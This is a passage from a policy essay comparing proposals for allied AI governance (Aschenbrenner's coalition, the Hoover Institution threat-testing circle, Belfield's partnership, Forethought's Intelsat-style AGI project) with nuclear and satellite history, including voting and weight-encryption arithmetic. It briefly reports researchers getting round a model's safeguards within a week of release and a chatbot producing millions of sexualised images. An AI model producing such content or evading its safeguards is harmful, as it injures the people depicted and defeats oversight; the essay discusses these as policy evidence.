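A coalition on AI could avoid part of this history by operating openly. If the Senate approved an allied right of consent as part of a treaty, a later administration would find it harder to drop. But senators objected to that right in 1947, and their successors might refuse to approve it. NATO's members accepted a weaker promise, that they would be consulted if time and circumstances allowed. Their Nuclear Planning Group has lasted for sixty years, while the Quebec clause lasted less than five.

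Allied contributions to AI may also hold their value for longer. Britain mostly brought ideas and people to the Manhattan Project, and it could not take the knowledge back once the Americans had learned what they needed. Japan and South Korea would supply parts of a chip industry that an AI project needs every time it expands. On this reasoning, they would keep their influence longer than a country that contributed a laboratory's research, but only until the United States could make those parts itself or AI systems could design replacements for them.

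### The revival of 1958

The nuclear partnership eventually resumed after the Quebec Agreement ended. In January 1947, partly because of the McMahon Act, British ministers had decided to build their own bomb, which Britain tested in October 1952. British leaders hoped the test would persuade Washington to resume cooperation, but the United States tested a true hydrogen bomb a month later and was ahead again. Britain exploded its own hydrogen bomb in November 1957.

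The following July the two governments signed the US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement, and Congress amended the McMahon Act to permit the exchange. Under the agreement, which is still in force, they share nuclear materials, technology and information. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, called it "the Great Prize".

This is a serious objection to reading 1943 only as a betrayal. Britain lost its place in 1946 but recovered much of it twelve years later, and the relationship has lasted far longer than the original pact. A defender of Aschenbrenner's coalition could argue that democracies with common enemies tend to resume cooperation, even after a serious break.

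However, the 1958 agreement restored cooperation but not Britain's old veto over American weapons. Britain also had to develop a hydrogen bomb first, at great expense, so that it had something to exchange. For a middle power, the nearest equivalent would be its own frontier model, which few could afford. Aschenbrenner expects AI to advance so fast that a lead of months might decide the military balance. If he is right, a country that lost its place in a superintelligence project could not wait twelve years to get it back, as Britain did.

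### How the forecast stood in 2026

Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the essay's predictions against events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts he examined had come true, had gained supporting evidence or were on course. The political forecasts had done much worse. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and there was no coordinated coalition of democracies. Export controls had loosened, although the Commerce Department tightened some later in the year.

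It is too early to call the political forecasts wrong, because some of their deadlines run to 2027 or 2028. Some researchers still consider a government project a serious possibility. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development, and proposes ways to reduce the risks. But it notes that private companies still do most of the development, with little oversight. That remained true in late 2026, despite the administration's new task force and its accord with the companies. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and two other company heads proposed their own version of a coalition.

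Aschenbrenner seems to have predicted what would alarm Washington more accurately than how it would respond. He expected the first frightening demonstrations of AI to push the government into action, and named the autonomous hacking of critical systems as one possibility. In 2026 a model's hacking abilities had roughly this effect. But on 12 June the Commerce Department responded by cutting off access for all foreigners, including the British, Japanese and South Koreans he had wanted in the coalition.

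### The argument over the race with China

Aschenbrenner argues for the coalition because he thinks democracies must build superintelligence before China does. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he claims that superintelligence would give its owner complete military dominance, perhaps enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before it could use them. He thinks China could still catch up by stealing American algorithms and building power stations faster.

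Kannegieter argues that Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. If AGI is further away, governments have more time to negotiate and less reason to rush into an emergency project. Aschenbrenner partly concedes this, saying that ordinary regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly. The technical record that Dubach describes has made the 2027 forecast look more plausible than it did in 2024, but it doesn't show that AGI will arrive by then or that a short lead would be decisive.

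Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction that there will be a government project whether or not anyone likes it. Deogin (2024) objects in *Against Aschenbrenner* that Aschenbrenner's essay helps to create the dangerous world it describes. Drawing on the political scientist Nathan Sears, Deogin argues that states failed to remove several threats to humanity in the twentieth century because they treated them as matters of national defence. Leaders who think this way turn to military force and deterrence instead of treating the danger as one that all countries share. The title of Richard Hanania's review, *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, raises a related worry that loud American talk of a race could bring China into it.

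Aschenbrenner had answered some of this in advance. He expected the Chinese leadership to notice the importance of AGI whether or not he wrote about it, as AI companies' revenues soared and their data centres grew. He called the hope for an early safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to reduce their arsenals in the 1980s because each would still have thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building a few more would gain little. With superintelligence, a country that secretly broke the treaty might gain a decisive advantage within months.

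He also argues that a large lead is the best protection against an accident. A coalition two years ahead could spend part of that time on safety, while one only two months ahead would feel forced to rush. Once it was clear that America would win, the United States would offer to share the peaceful benefits with China and not interfere in its affairs, in return for China accepting limits on dangerous technology.

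The argument about treaties is a good one if months matter that much and inspectors could not detect a secret project in time, but neither is certain. Aschenbrenner's claim to be merely descriptive is weaker, because he also calls the government project the only sane option and tells readers that the United States must win. An official who believed him would have good reason to start the race he predicts. The later deal depends on China waiting calmly while the United States pulls ahead, yet he fears that countries falling behind would be tempted to attack the leader's data centres.

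The race would also affect how much say allies could have. In a close contest, an ally that asked for a three-month pause would seem to be asking for a Chinese victory. With a two-year lead, Washington could consider the request with less risk. But American intelligence agencies would probably estimate the lead, and a president who wanted to go ahead could always say that it was too short.

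## The Hoover Institution plan for a small allied circle to test dangerous AI

Six months after Aschenbrenner's essay, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposed an allied coalition with a narrower task. Its members would work out in secret what hostile governments, criminals or an uncontrolled AI system could do with the most advanced models, and would build defences. The Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, published the paper. Its four authors were Philip Zelikow, a historian and former diplomat; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation.

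They set a higher bar for AGI than Aschenbrenner does, defining it as systems that reach or begin to exceed the upper limits of human ability in all or most kinds of thinking. They take no position on how soon AGI will arrive, and think governments need the coalition regardless.

### What the inner circle would do

AI companies already test their products for misuse. But a hostile state could train a different model on data that no company has, such as military records. Companies have little commercial reason to study that danger and lack the secret intelligence to do it well. Zelikow and his co-authors therefore want governments to take responsibility for studying it, with the companies' help.

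The evaluators would push existing models as far as an enemy might, and would also train new ones designed to do harm. The paper compares this to vaccine research, where scientists must handle and sometimes create dangerous viruses. Building a model to break into power stations, for example, might show engineers which weaknesses to repair first, and would also teach intelligence services how to recognise similar work in another country.

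Testing dangerous AI to improve safety is itself risky, since a thief who stole such a model would have a ready-made weapon. The Hoover Institution paper calls the work "fraught" and says it would probably need tighter security than companies could provide without government help. Each additional member state would add people and buildings to protect, which is a good argument for a small circle.

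Private companies have most of the money and expertise. An American president could use the Defense Production Act to make them take part, although the Hoover plan favors making the work worthwhile for them. No ally has that power over an American company, so a British member of the circle would depend on Washington, or on the companies' goodwill, for the models it was supposed to test.

### The three circles

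Zelikow and his co-authors place the secret work inside two wider circles.

| Circle | Members | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition for AI defence | The United States and Britain, then selected allies | Secret threat evaluation and countermeasures |
| Producers and suppliers | Countries important to the supply of chips and compute, possibly including China | Conditions for sharing AI and its hardware, and common safety guidance |
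| Wider international community | Any interested country, including China | Scientific reports and open discussion of the risks |

The suppliers' group is possible because the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel dominate the hardware supply chain outside China. In one version, the leading AI producers would share the benefits of safe systems with countries that agreed to regulate AI at home, and might enforce the bargain by withholding hardware. The authors consider this worth discussing but don't endorse it. They also note that data centres and software services follow a different pattern from chips.

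For the outer circle, they point to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, whose panel then included 30 countries. It is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research for governments.

Separate circles would let the allies keep secrets while still talking to China. Zelikow said in a Hoover Institution interview that Americans could discuss general AI safety with the Chinese but could not include them in the group studying the most dangerous capabilities. This might work, since nuclear rivals have often talked about safety. However, Chinese scientists may be less candid if they know the American government is training harmful models in secret.

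The important distinction for allies is between countries inside the core and those outside it. Japan's role in the chip industry would give it a strong claim to a place among the suppliers, but admitting it to the secret work would be a separate political decision.

### Why the core would start with Britain

The United States and Britain were already working together. Their new AI safety institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024. ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* describes it as a plan to develop tests together, run at least one joint exercise and explore staff exchanges. By December the institutes had begun testing unreleased models from three leading companies. Zelikow and his co-authors thought the British might be further along in the most sensitive security tests.

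They also had practical reasons to involve more than one country. AI companies recruit from all over the world, and enough of their staff would have to believe the work made many countries safer. The paper accepts the choice to put civilian institutes in charge, partly because American arms export rules tend to obstruct work with foreigners.

The Hoover Institution plan advises against automatically extending such a partnership to the rest of the Five Eyes, although many people in Washington would naturally do so. The Five Eyes grew out of cooperation on intercepting signals in the Second World War, and a country that is good at this may have few people who can test a frontier model. The plan would borrow the alliance's habits of building trust and protecting secrets, but would judge each country's membership on its merits.

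They want members that are "ready, willing, and able", but they name no third country and do not say what a country would have to do to join. They expected that deciding how to approach other allies would be among the hardest choices of 2025.

In May 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, as it is now called, agreed with its Australian counterpart to work together on testing methods and share research findings. Australia may learn more about testing from this, but the agreement does not give it unreleased American models to test.

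### Nuclear history as a guide to membership

Zelikow and his co-authors compare the choice of members to the arguments between 1942 and 1963 over sharing nuclear knowledge, which also began with close cooperation between the Americans and the British. After Britain, the hardest cases were France and West Germany. They write that President Eisenhower moved towards more sharing and President Kennedy finally retreated from it. Those decisions, along with choices in West Germany and Japan, led towards the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

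The comparison is useful, but it also shows a risk in the Hoover plan. An ally's place depended on who was president, and even Britain lost much of its access for twelve years.

### The case against arms-control templates

The Hoover Institution plan draws on nuclear history for lessons about sharing secrets with allies, but it rejects past arms-control agreements as a template for AI. The most obvious reason it gives is that companies control the technology. This was still mostly true in 2026, even after the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June showed that Washington could cut off a model within hours. Private ownership means that an AI treaty would have to bind companies too, but it does not rule out arms control, since inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit commercial chemical plants.

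They also argue that controls open to every country have a bad record, with mixed results for nuclear weapons and discouraging ones for biological and chemical weapons. The chemical example is weaker than they suggest, because members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023, although Syria used chemical weapons after joining. The biological example is probably the better guide to AI, because a laboratory, like a data centre, can do peaceful and harmful work with much the same equipment.

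Rivals also took a long time to reach agreements. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first nuclear agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 18 years after Hiroshima and only after the worst of their confrontation had passed. The Hoover Institution paper argues that successful agreements depended on some shared understanding of each side's security needs and of how inspectors could check compliance. Neither exists for AI, which is a serious obstacle. But the delay does not show that allies reach arrangements any faster, since NATO set up its Nuclear Planning Group 21 years after Hiroshima.

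I find their remaining reason less persuasive.

The Hoover Institution plan calls it premature to divide countries formally into "haves" and "have nots" before the leading countries have settled their own principles. But a secret core group creates the same division in practice. With written rules, the countries outside the group would at least know what to expect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, promises countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology.

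All these objections concern treaties with rivals or with the whole world. They don't apply to a consultative body of allies like the Nuclear Planning Group, whose members never had to inspect one another.

### What an ally would gain

A member of the core would receive information about the dangers and take part in the work. Its scientists would work directly with the models, which is closer contact than most European ministers ever had with American nuclear weapons. It would plan defences jointly with the United States but would not help write guidelines for American decisions about AI.

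Zelikow and colleagues say that regulating the industry is a job for each country, not for the evaluators. If British testers found that an unreleased American model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, they could tell regulators in London and Washington. The British regulators might restrict the model in Britain, but only the American authorities or the company could stop its release in the United States.

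The testers' findings might have more effect in court. If the institutes published evidence that a product's catastrophic risks far outweighed its benefits, a company that sold it anyway could face ruinous claims for damages. The paper also predicts that voluntary guidance will develop into standards that companies could follow to limit their liability. An ally could influence companies in this way if its findings became public, but much of the core's work would be too secret to publish.

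The coalition would not give an ally a say over AGI either, even after years of defensive work. The plan calls that work a "base camp" and leaves open whether governments should push on to the AGI "summit" and which institutions would lead the attempt.

### The American institute after 2024

In his interview, Zelikow urged the new Trump administration not to discard the American AI Safety Institute along with the Biden policies it disliked. The administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation, and that the centre continued testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's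 name that February.

CAISI expanded its testing through agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced on 5 May 2026. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allow classified testing. This is close to what the Hoover plan proposed for companies' products, but NIST does not mention training hostile models to see what an enemy could do.

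The centre remained fragile. In April the administration pushed out its new director after four days, and his successor resigned within months. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By mid-October the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

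ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. That might bring the centre more money and attention, but critics fear politics will influence its findings. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre may still share results with Britain in private, but allies that rely on its publications now learn less from it.

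### Britain's access to American models

The British institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. In September 2026, Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time, with Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

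Later that month the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays a Politico report, quotes a senior official giving the reason as "Because they're American companies". The official also said this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, Astra may have reached the British testers only after an American review. Anthropic appears to have complied, although the request was not an export order.

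Washington soon relented. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute would again be able to test leading models before release. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the institute was already evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The September request, however, concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and the announcement did not show that the British had those two companies' newest models.

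Britain lobbied to recover its access and succeeded in weeks, far faster than it recovered nuclear cooperation after 1946. The 2024 memorandum had not protected that access, although the AI Security Institute describes the agreement as covering shared access to models. British access still depends on the companies' willingness to share and the White House's willingness to let them. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how durable any agreement with Washington would be, he replied that anyone who relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (republished by NDTV Profit as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

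### Whether testing has changed a release

The governments and companies involved say that government testing has changed some products. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that they had worked with both institutes to evaluate and strengthen their safeguards. NIST also says its agreements support voluntary improvements. These organisations have an interest in showing that the system works, but companies would have little reason to give testers such deep access if they ignored everything the testers found.

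A limited search found no public case in which either institute's results delayed a release. There may have been some, since companies need not explain why a launch date slipped, and the British government does not usually say which models its institute is testing.

Testing has not always prevented problems. British testers examined Fable's safeguards before its release in June 2026, but Amazon's researchers found a way round them by the end of the week it was released. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that the institute's work had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images. Her complaint is a fairer criticism of voluntary testing than of the testers, because they can report a problem but cannot make a company fix it.

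Narayan defended the voluntary system in August but did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Parliament could forbid companies to offer untested models in Britain, which would give the institute's findings more force there, but it could not require the US government to let a company send a model to London for testing.

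## A jointly owned AGI project: Belfield's allied partnership and Forethought's Intelsat model

The Hoover Institution's coalition would let selected allies study dangerous models but give them no part in deciding whether to build AGI. Other authors have proposed that governments build AGI together, which would give an ally a stake in the project and, in the most detailed version, a vote. The influence of that vote would depend on a few percentage points and on some rules the author left unsettled.

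### The shared laboratories of 2023

Two proposals in 2023 described an AI project that many countries would share. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it. The paper used Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries, as one model for the partnership. The Collaborative would have to be global because its main purpose would be to help societies that commercial developers neglect, for instance by offering affordable systems that work in their languages.

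They also had the more speculative aim of calming a race between rival states. A neutral coalition with powerful AI of its own might do this by making it less dangerous to fall behind. But Ho and colleagues had doubts about both aims. Many countries lack the training and infrastructure to benefit from AI even with access to it, and a body that distributes powerful general-purpose models may also be distributing weapons.

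*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) went much further, proposing a consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would forbid anyone else to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, and cloud companies would enforce the limit. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ by Belfield's figures, twenty times as much. Researchers at a heavily guarded site, possibly in Singapore, would first try to build provably safe models as capable as existing ones, and only then build anything more capable.

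MAGIC also had to be global, because a ban achieves little if a major country ignores it. Every state could join, and the United States and China might jointly sponsor the project. *Taking control* (2023) presents the same consortium as a way to give the world democratic oversight of AGI. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed no voting rule and set aside the question of whether governments would agree to the ban. They also conceded that open membership conflicts with secrecy, and suggested that many countries could join the ban while few took part in the most advanced research. Under that arrangement, a middle power might give up its own frontier models without taking part in that research.

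The Collaborative was mostly about the gap between rich and poor countries, and MAGIC was about preventing a catastrophe. Neither plan was designed to address allies' dependence on Washington.

### Belfield's partnership

Belfield proposed a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership alongside his inspection agency and chip agreement. The United States and its allies would build frontier AI together and exclude China. The partners might include Britain, some of the EU's NATO members, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC would take part.

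People often call this kind of plan a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Belfield thinks the comparison is misleading, because frontier AI has far more military uses than particle physics, and he considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. He prefers the example of the F-35 fighter, a project that the American company Lockheed Martin led and allies partly funded. An ally's contribution affected how much technology it received, which contracts its firms could bid for and how soon it got its aircraft. Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

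The partnership would grow in stages:

1. Governments agree on a pilot project and promise to buy the next generation of AI chips, since companies will already have ordered the current one.
2. The partners build a data centre, probably in the United States, and train a frontier model there.
3. If the pilot goes well, they repeat it on a larger scale every year or two.
4. Private and national projects join the partnership.
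5. The partnership makes agreements with adversaries, perhaps with inspections like those in arms control.

Chips would be the main incentive to join. The best AI chips go out of date within a few years, so nobody can stay at the frontier by stockpiling them. The chip agreement would limit imports of these chips, and signing it might be a condition of joining the partnership. Manufacturers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. The partnership would pass them on to licensed companies when the next generation arrived. Private companies outside the partnership could not get the chips needed for frontier training, so governments would not have to ban them from doing it.

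The agency might also monitor the partnership itself. Belfield compares a trained model to the fuel that a uranium enrichment plant sends to power stations. The partnership could send the model's weights to a licensed body in each member country, which would adapt the model and offer it to local users. Inspectors would check that nobody copied it or gave it dangerous abilities.

### What Belfield's partners would gain

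Belfield ranks his partnership against a private project and a purely American government project. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, and avoiding races and misuse. He ranks it behind the government project for security and last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement. He argues that a president would find it hard to start a dangerous training run in secret if a dozen governments had to know about it. A rival might also be less afraid of a surprise attack, because the president would have to persuade all the partners to agree to it.

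His argument about cost has held up less well, because private investment has gone further than it implied. He expected a frontier data centre in 2030 to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and thought a company that paid for one would be betting its future on it. The largest American firms together already spend that much in a year, though they may still run out of money if costs keep rising.

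Belfield thinks the American government is more likely to notify and consult its allies and then decide than to give them votes. He considers consensus, one vote per country, and votes weighted by contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund. All of these could cause deadlock or let the allies outvote Washington. Without a vote, an ally would help pay for the project, as a co-owner does, but would have only a right to be consulted.

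He relies instead on the allies' ability to leave. Washington would have to act in ways most partners could accept, or they would withdraw. This is a weak check if the data centres are in the United States and American agencies guard them. An ally that left could stop paying for the next model but could not recover what it had spent on the last one. It would be better off if it already held a copy of the weights, although the copy would soon be out of date.

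Belfield also writes that the Manhattan Project excluded Britain and Canada from its decisions. He overlooks the consent clause in the Quebec Agreement and the committee both countries sat on. But Britain soon lost its right of consent, which somewhat supports his low expectations.

One mechanism in Belfield's chip agreement could give allies much more power. Manufacturers could design chips that begin a large training run only after several parties have approved it with cryptographic signatures. Belfield compares this to giving each party a veto. He wants the mechanism mainly to make smuggled chips useless. It could also require a Japanese or Dutch signature before an American training run, though he does not propose using it that way.

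### Forethought's plan for joint ownership

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes giving allies shares and votes in the project. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote it for the research organisation Forethought and also posted it on a forum as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026). By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, which is a much stricter definition than some authors use.

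MacAskill has two main aims. He wants one project to have a monopoly on developing AGI, at least for a short time, so that it can slow down or pause for a few months when AI begins to speed up its own development. He also wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence and sliding into dictatorship. His model for this "Intelsat for AGI" is Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network in the 1960s.

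The nine founders would be the Five Eyes, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Unlike Belfield, MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group because he hopes China will join later. Taiwan could still invest under the name Chinese Taipei, which it uses at the World Trade Organization. Other countries and very large companies could also buy shares.

Members would agree not to train models outside the project with more than 10²⁷ operations, about fifty times what GPT-4 took, unless the project approved the model and could check that it would not be able to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise carry out, and would own the resulting models. Half of its computing power would be in the United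 States and half in other founding countries.

Countries that did not join could still benefit if they stopped training frontier models and did not attack members. They would receive some of the profits, cheap but restricted access to models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

### Shares and votes

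The project's shares would be divided as follows.

| Shareholder | Share of equity | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries only |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half of it in equal parts and half by population | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because Forethought ties votes to equity but lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. A country given a few shares for good behaviour without joining might therefore have no vote.

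An ally could try to influence AI by buying shares in the companies, but a share in this project would come with treaty rights and a claim on the profits. The share would be expensive. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue, and 15 per cent of that is $150 billion. If the eight allies split this equally, each would pay nearly $19 billion for less than 2 per cent of the equity.

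A board of governors would run the project, with a seat for every country that had provided more than 1 per cent of the investment. MacAskill doesn't say how the eight allies would divide their 15 per cent. If they did so by the size of their economies, New Zealand would contribute too little to get a seat, despite being a founder.

### Who could block a deployment

Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which the United States would have on its own. For major decisions, MacAskill's summary requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but his draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes.

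Suppose the project has trained a powerful new model and the United States wants to deploy it. Deployment counts as a major decision, which requires 66⅔ of the 100 votes. The United States has 52, so it needs another 14⅔. The table applies MacAskill's numbers to this case, assuming that the 10 points for countries in good standing carry votes.

| Rule | What Washington needs | What the eight allied founders can do |
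|---|---|---|
| Summary of the proposal | Another 14⅔ votes and the agreement of five allied founders | Any four can block the deployment. |
| Draft treaty, if countries buy all the shares on sale | Another 14⅔ votes from any country | They cannot block it, even together. |
| Draft treaty, if companies buy all the shares on sale and only voting shares count | Nothing more, since it has 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5% | They cannot block it. |
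| Draft treaty, if companies buy all the shares on sale and every share counts | Another 14⅔ votes from the 25 that remain | They can block it together, because the rest have only 62. |

The rule about founders therefore gives the allies their dependable veto. Under the rules in the summary, Britain, Canada, Japan and Germany could together stop the deployment even if every other country wanted it, but three allies could not. Blocking it by votes alone would take more than a third of the votes, and the eight allies have only 15.

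The draft treaty sets no limit on how much one country may buy, so China could in principle acquire all 23 points. The United States and China would then together have 75 votes, enough to deploy a model against the wishes of all eight allies. This is far-fetched, but it is strange for a project of democracies to permit it.

The missing rule about company shares matters even more. If only voting shares count, heavy investment by companies would give the United States a two-thirds majority by itself. It could then publish a model's weights, choose the company that develops AGI or amend the treaty without any allied votes. The United States could also have this majority at the start, before anyone had bought the shares on sale. A drafter could easily fix this by putting the rule about founders into the treaty.

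Under either rule, nobody could outvote the United States. Its opponents would never have more than 48 votes, too few even for a simple majority. The allies might be able to stop Washington from deploying a model, but they could not make it deploy one or share one with them.

### Who could block a training run

The allies would have less say over training. MacAskill's list of major decisions covers deployment, the release of weights, membership, enforcement, changes to the treaty and limits on a model's values, for example to keep it from being loyal to one country. The list does not mention training runs. Unless members added them to the list, Washington could start one with its own 52 votes, even if every other country objected. It could apparently also approve a large run by an American company outside the project, provided the company accepted the checks on automating AI research.

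The draft treaty does give allies indirect influence. Members would have to agree by a two-thirds majority on a responsible scaling policy, which would set the safeguards a developer needs before it builds more capable models. The allies might insist, for example, that no training run begin until the previous model had passed certain safety tests. This would be joint planning, and it would bind Washington more firmly than NATO's nuclear guidelines did, since it would rest on a treaty. But the United States could refuse to vote for a strict policy, and MacAskill doesn't say whether training would have to wait until members agreed on a policy.

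The 1943 clause requiring Britain's consent left the same gap. The project's tests could also do harm, and Australia's votes would not prevent another Medicare breach unless the scaling policy covered testing.

### Split weights and kill switches

The United States might seize the data centres on its territory once the project had built AGI, so MacAskill suggests adding a safeguard to the voting rules. The model weights would be encrypted so that unlocking them required the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought mentions Shamir's Secret Sharing, which encodes the key in a curve. Two points determine a straight line, while one point leaves its direction unknown, and a more complicated curve might take six points. Each of the nine founders would hold one point on such a curve. Any six could work out the key, but five together would learn nothing about it.

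New Zealand's piece would count for as much as America's. The United States would need five allies to unlock a model, but six allies could unlock one without the United States. They would also have somewhere to run it, since half the computing power would be abroad. If Washington ordered the project to cut off foreigners, as it ordered Anthropic to do in June 2026, the allies might be able to keep the model running, though doing so would probably break the voting rules.

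The technique protects weights in storage, but a computer normally has to unlock them to run the model, and whoever controls the building might be able to copy them then. MacAskill proposes the technique only "if technically feasible".

MacAskill also wants every data centre to have a kill switch that the leaders of all the founding countries can use. He does not say how many leaders would have to agree. If one could use it alone, the smallest ally would have a stronger veto than any voting rule could provide, and a panicky or bribed official could do enormous damage. He admits that the United States might not accept such switches, and offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those.

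His draft treaty includes none of these safeguards. It gives the allies half the computing power but no pieces of the key and no switches.

### How the American share of Intelsat fell

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) shows that the United States once accepted similar voting rules for an important technology. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the satellites, which the members estimated from telephone traffic. They included very long-distance domestic calls, so calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico increased the American share.

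The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes. Its share fell as other countries joined, but newcomers could hold at most 17 per cent in total, which Forethought says guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 per cent. These figures do not quite fit, because reducing 60.1 by 17 per cent gives 49.9. Either the initial share was nearer 61 per cent or another rule set the minimum.

Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 points between them, so the United States also needed some European support. If members had not agreed within 60 days, however, the requirement fell to 8.5 points for decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites. The United States could then proceed with the votes of those three countries, even if all of Europe objected. In practice, members made most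 decisions unanimously.

The AGI project could adopt the time limit, which would reduce the risk of deadlock while still requiring Washington to persuade someone. But 60 days might be a long delay if AI were improving as fast as MacAskill thinks possible, and the allies would lose their veto just by waiting.

Intelsat's first rules were temporary. The United States had wanted a quick agreement on favourable terms, and in return it promised to negotiate permanent rules later. Those talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. The agreements capped the American share at 40 per cent, however much the country used the satellites. They also required COMSAT, the American company that had managed the system, to hand over management to Intelsat by 1979.

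Washington had expected to lose influence as other countries caught up with its technology. It cared most about the early decisions, especially what type of satellite to build, and had already made them. Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It remained an intergovernmental body until it was privatised in 2001.

The draft AGI treaty is temporary too. Its members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If the American share then fell from 52 to 40 per cent, the United States could still block major decisions, because the other members' 60 per cent would be too little to pass them. But it could no longer make ordinary decisions alone, and the other members could outvote it on a training run.

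That would be a large gain for the allies if it came in time, but five years after AGI the members might be negotiating over a superintelligence that already existed. The allies could expect the American lead in satellites to shrink. AGI might increase the American lead instead, and Forethought accepts that the United States would then be less willing to give up influence later in exchange for control now.

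### How satellites differ from AGI

Communications satellites had military uses but were mainly commercial, and armed forces set up separate systems for secret messages. AGI could help with intelligence, hacking, drones and weapons research, so Washington would have more reason to keep it to itself. Even Intelsat had trouble getting technical information about military satellites because of American arms export rules. An AGI project with data centres in six or seven countries would face the same problem every day unless Congress exempted it.

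Forethought's 2025 study suggests that limiting membership to the Five Eyes would make it easier to share military technology. But that limit would exclude the four founders MacAskill later chose for their role in the chip supply chain.

Governments also played a larger part in developing satellites than in developing AI. The American government paid for much of the early research and controlled all the rockets that could launch satellites, whereas private companies develop the leading AI models and own most of the chips. The project would therefore have to buy into an existing industry or persuade companies to join. MacAskill's plan to hire companies would help, but the project would then depend on the companies it was supposed to oversee.

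Forethought calls Intelsat a proof of concept for a multilateral project in a strategically important technology. This seems fair, because the United States could have built the satellites alone and chose to share them. But it is weaker evidence that the arrangement would survive a serious quarrel, because losing a vote on superintelligence might put a country's independence at risk, whereas losing one in Intelsat might have meant paying too much for a launch.

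### MacAskill's doubts

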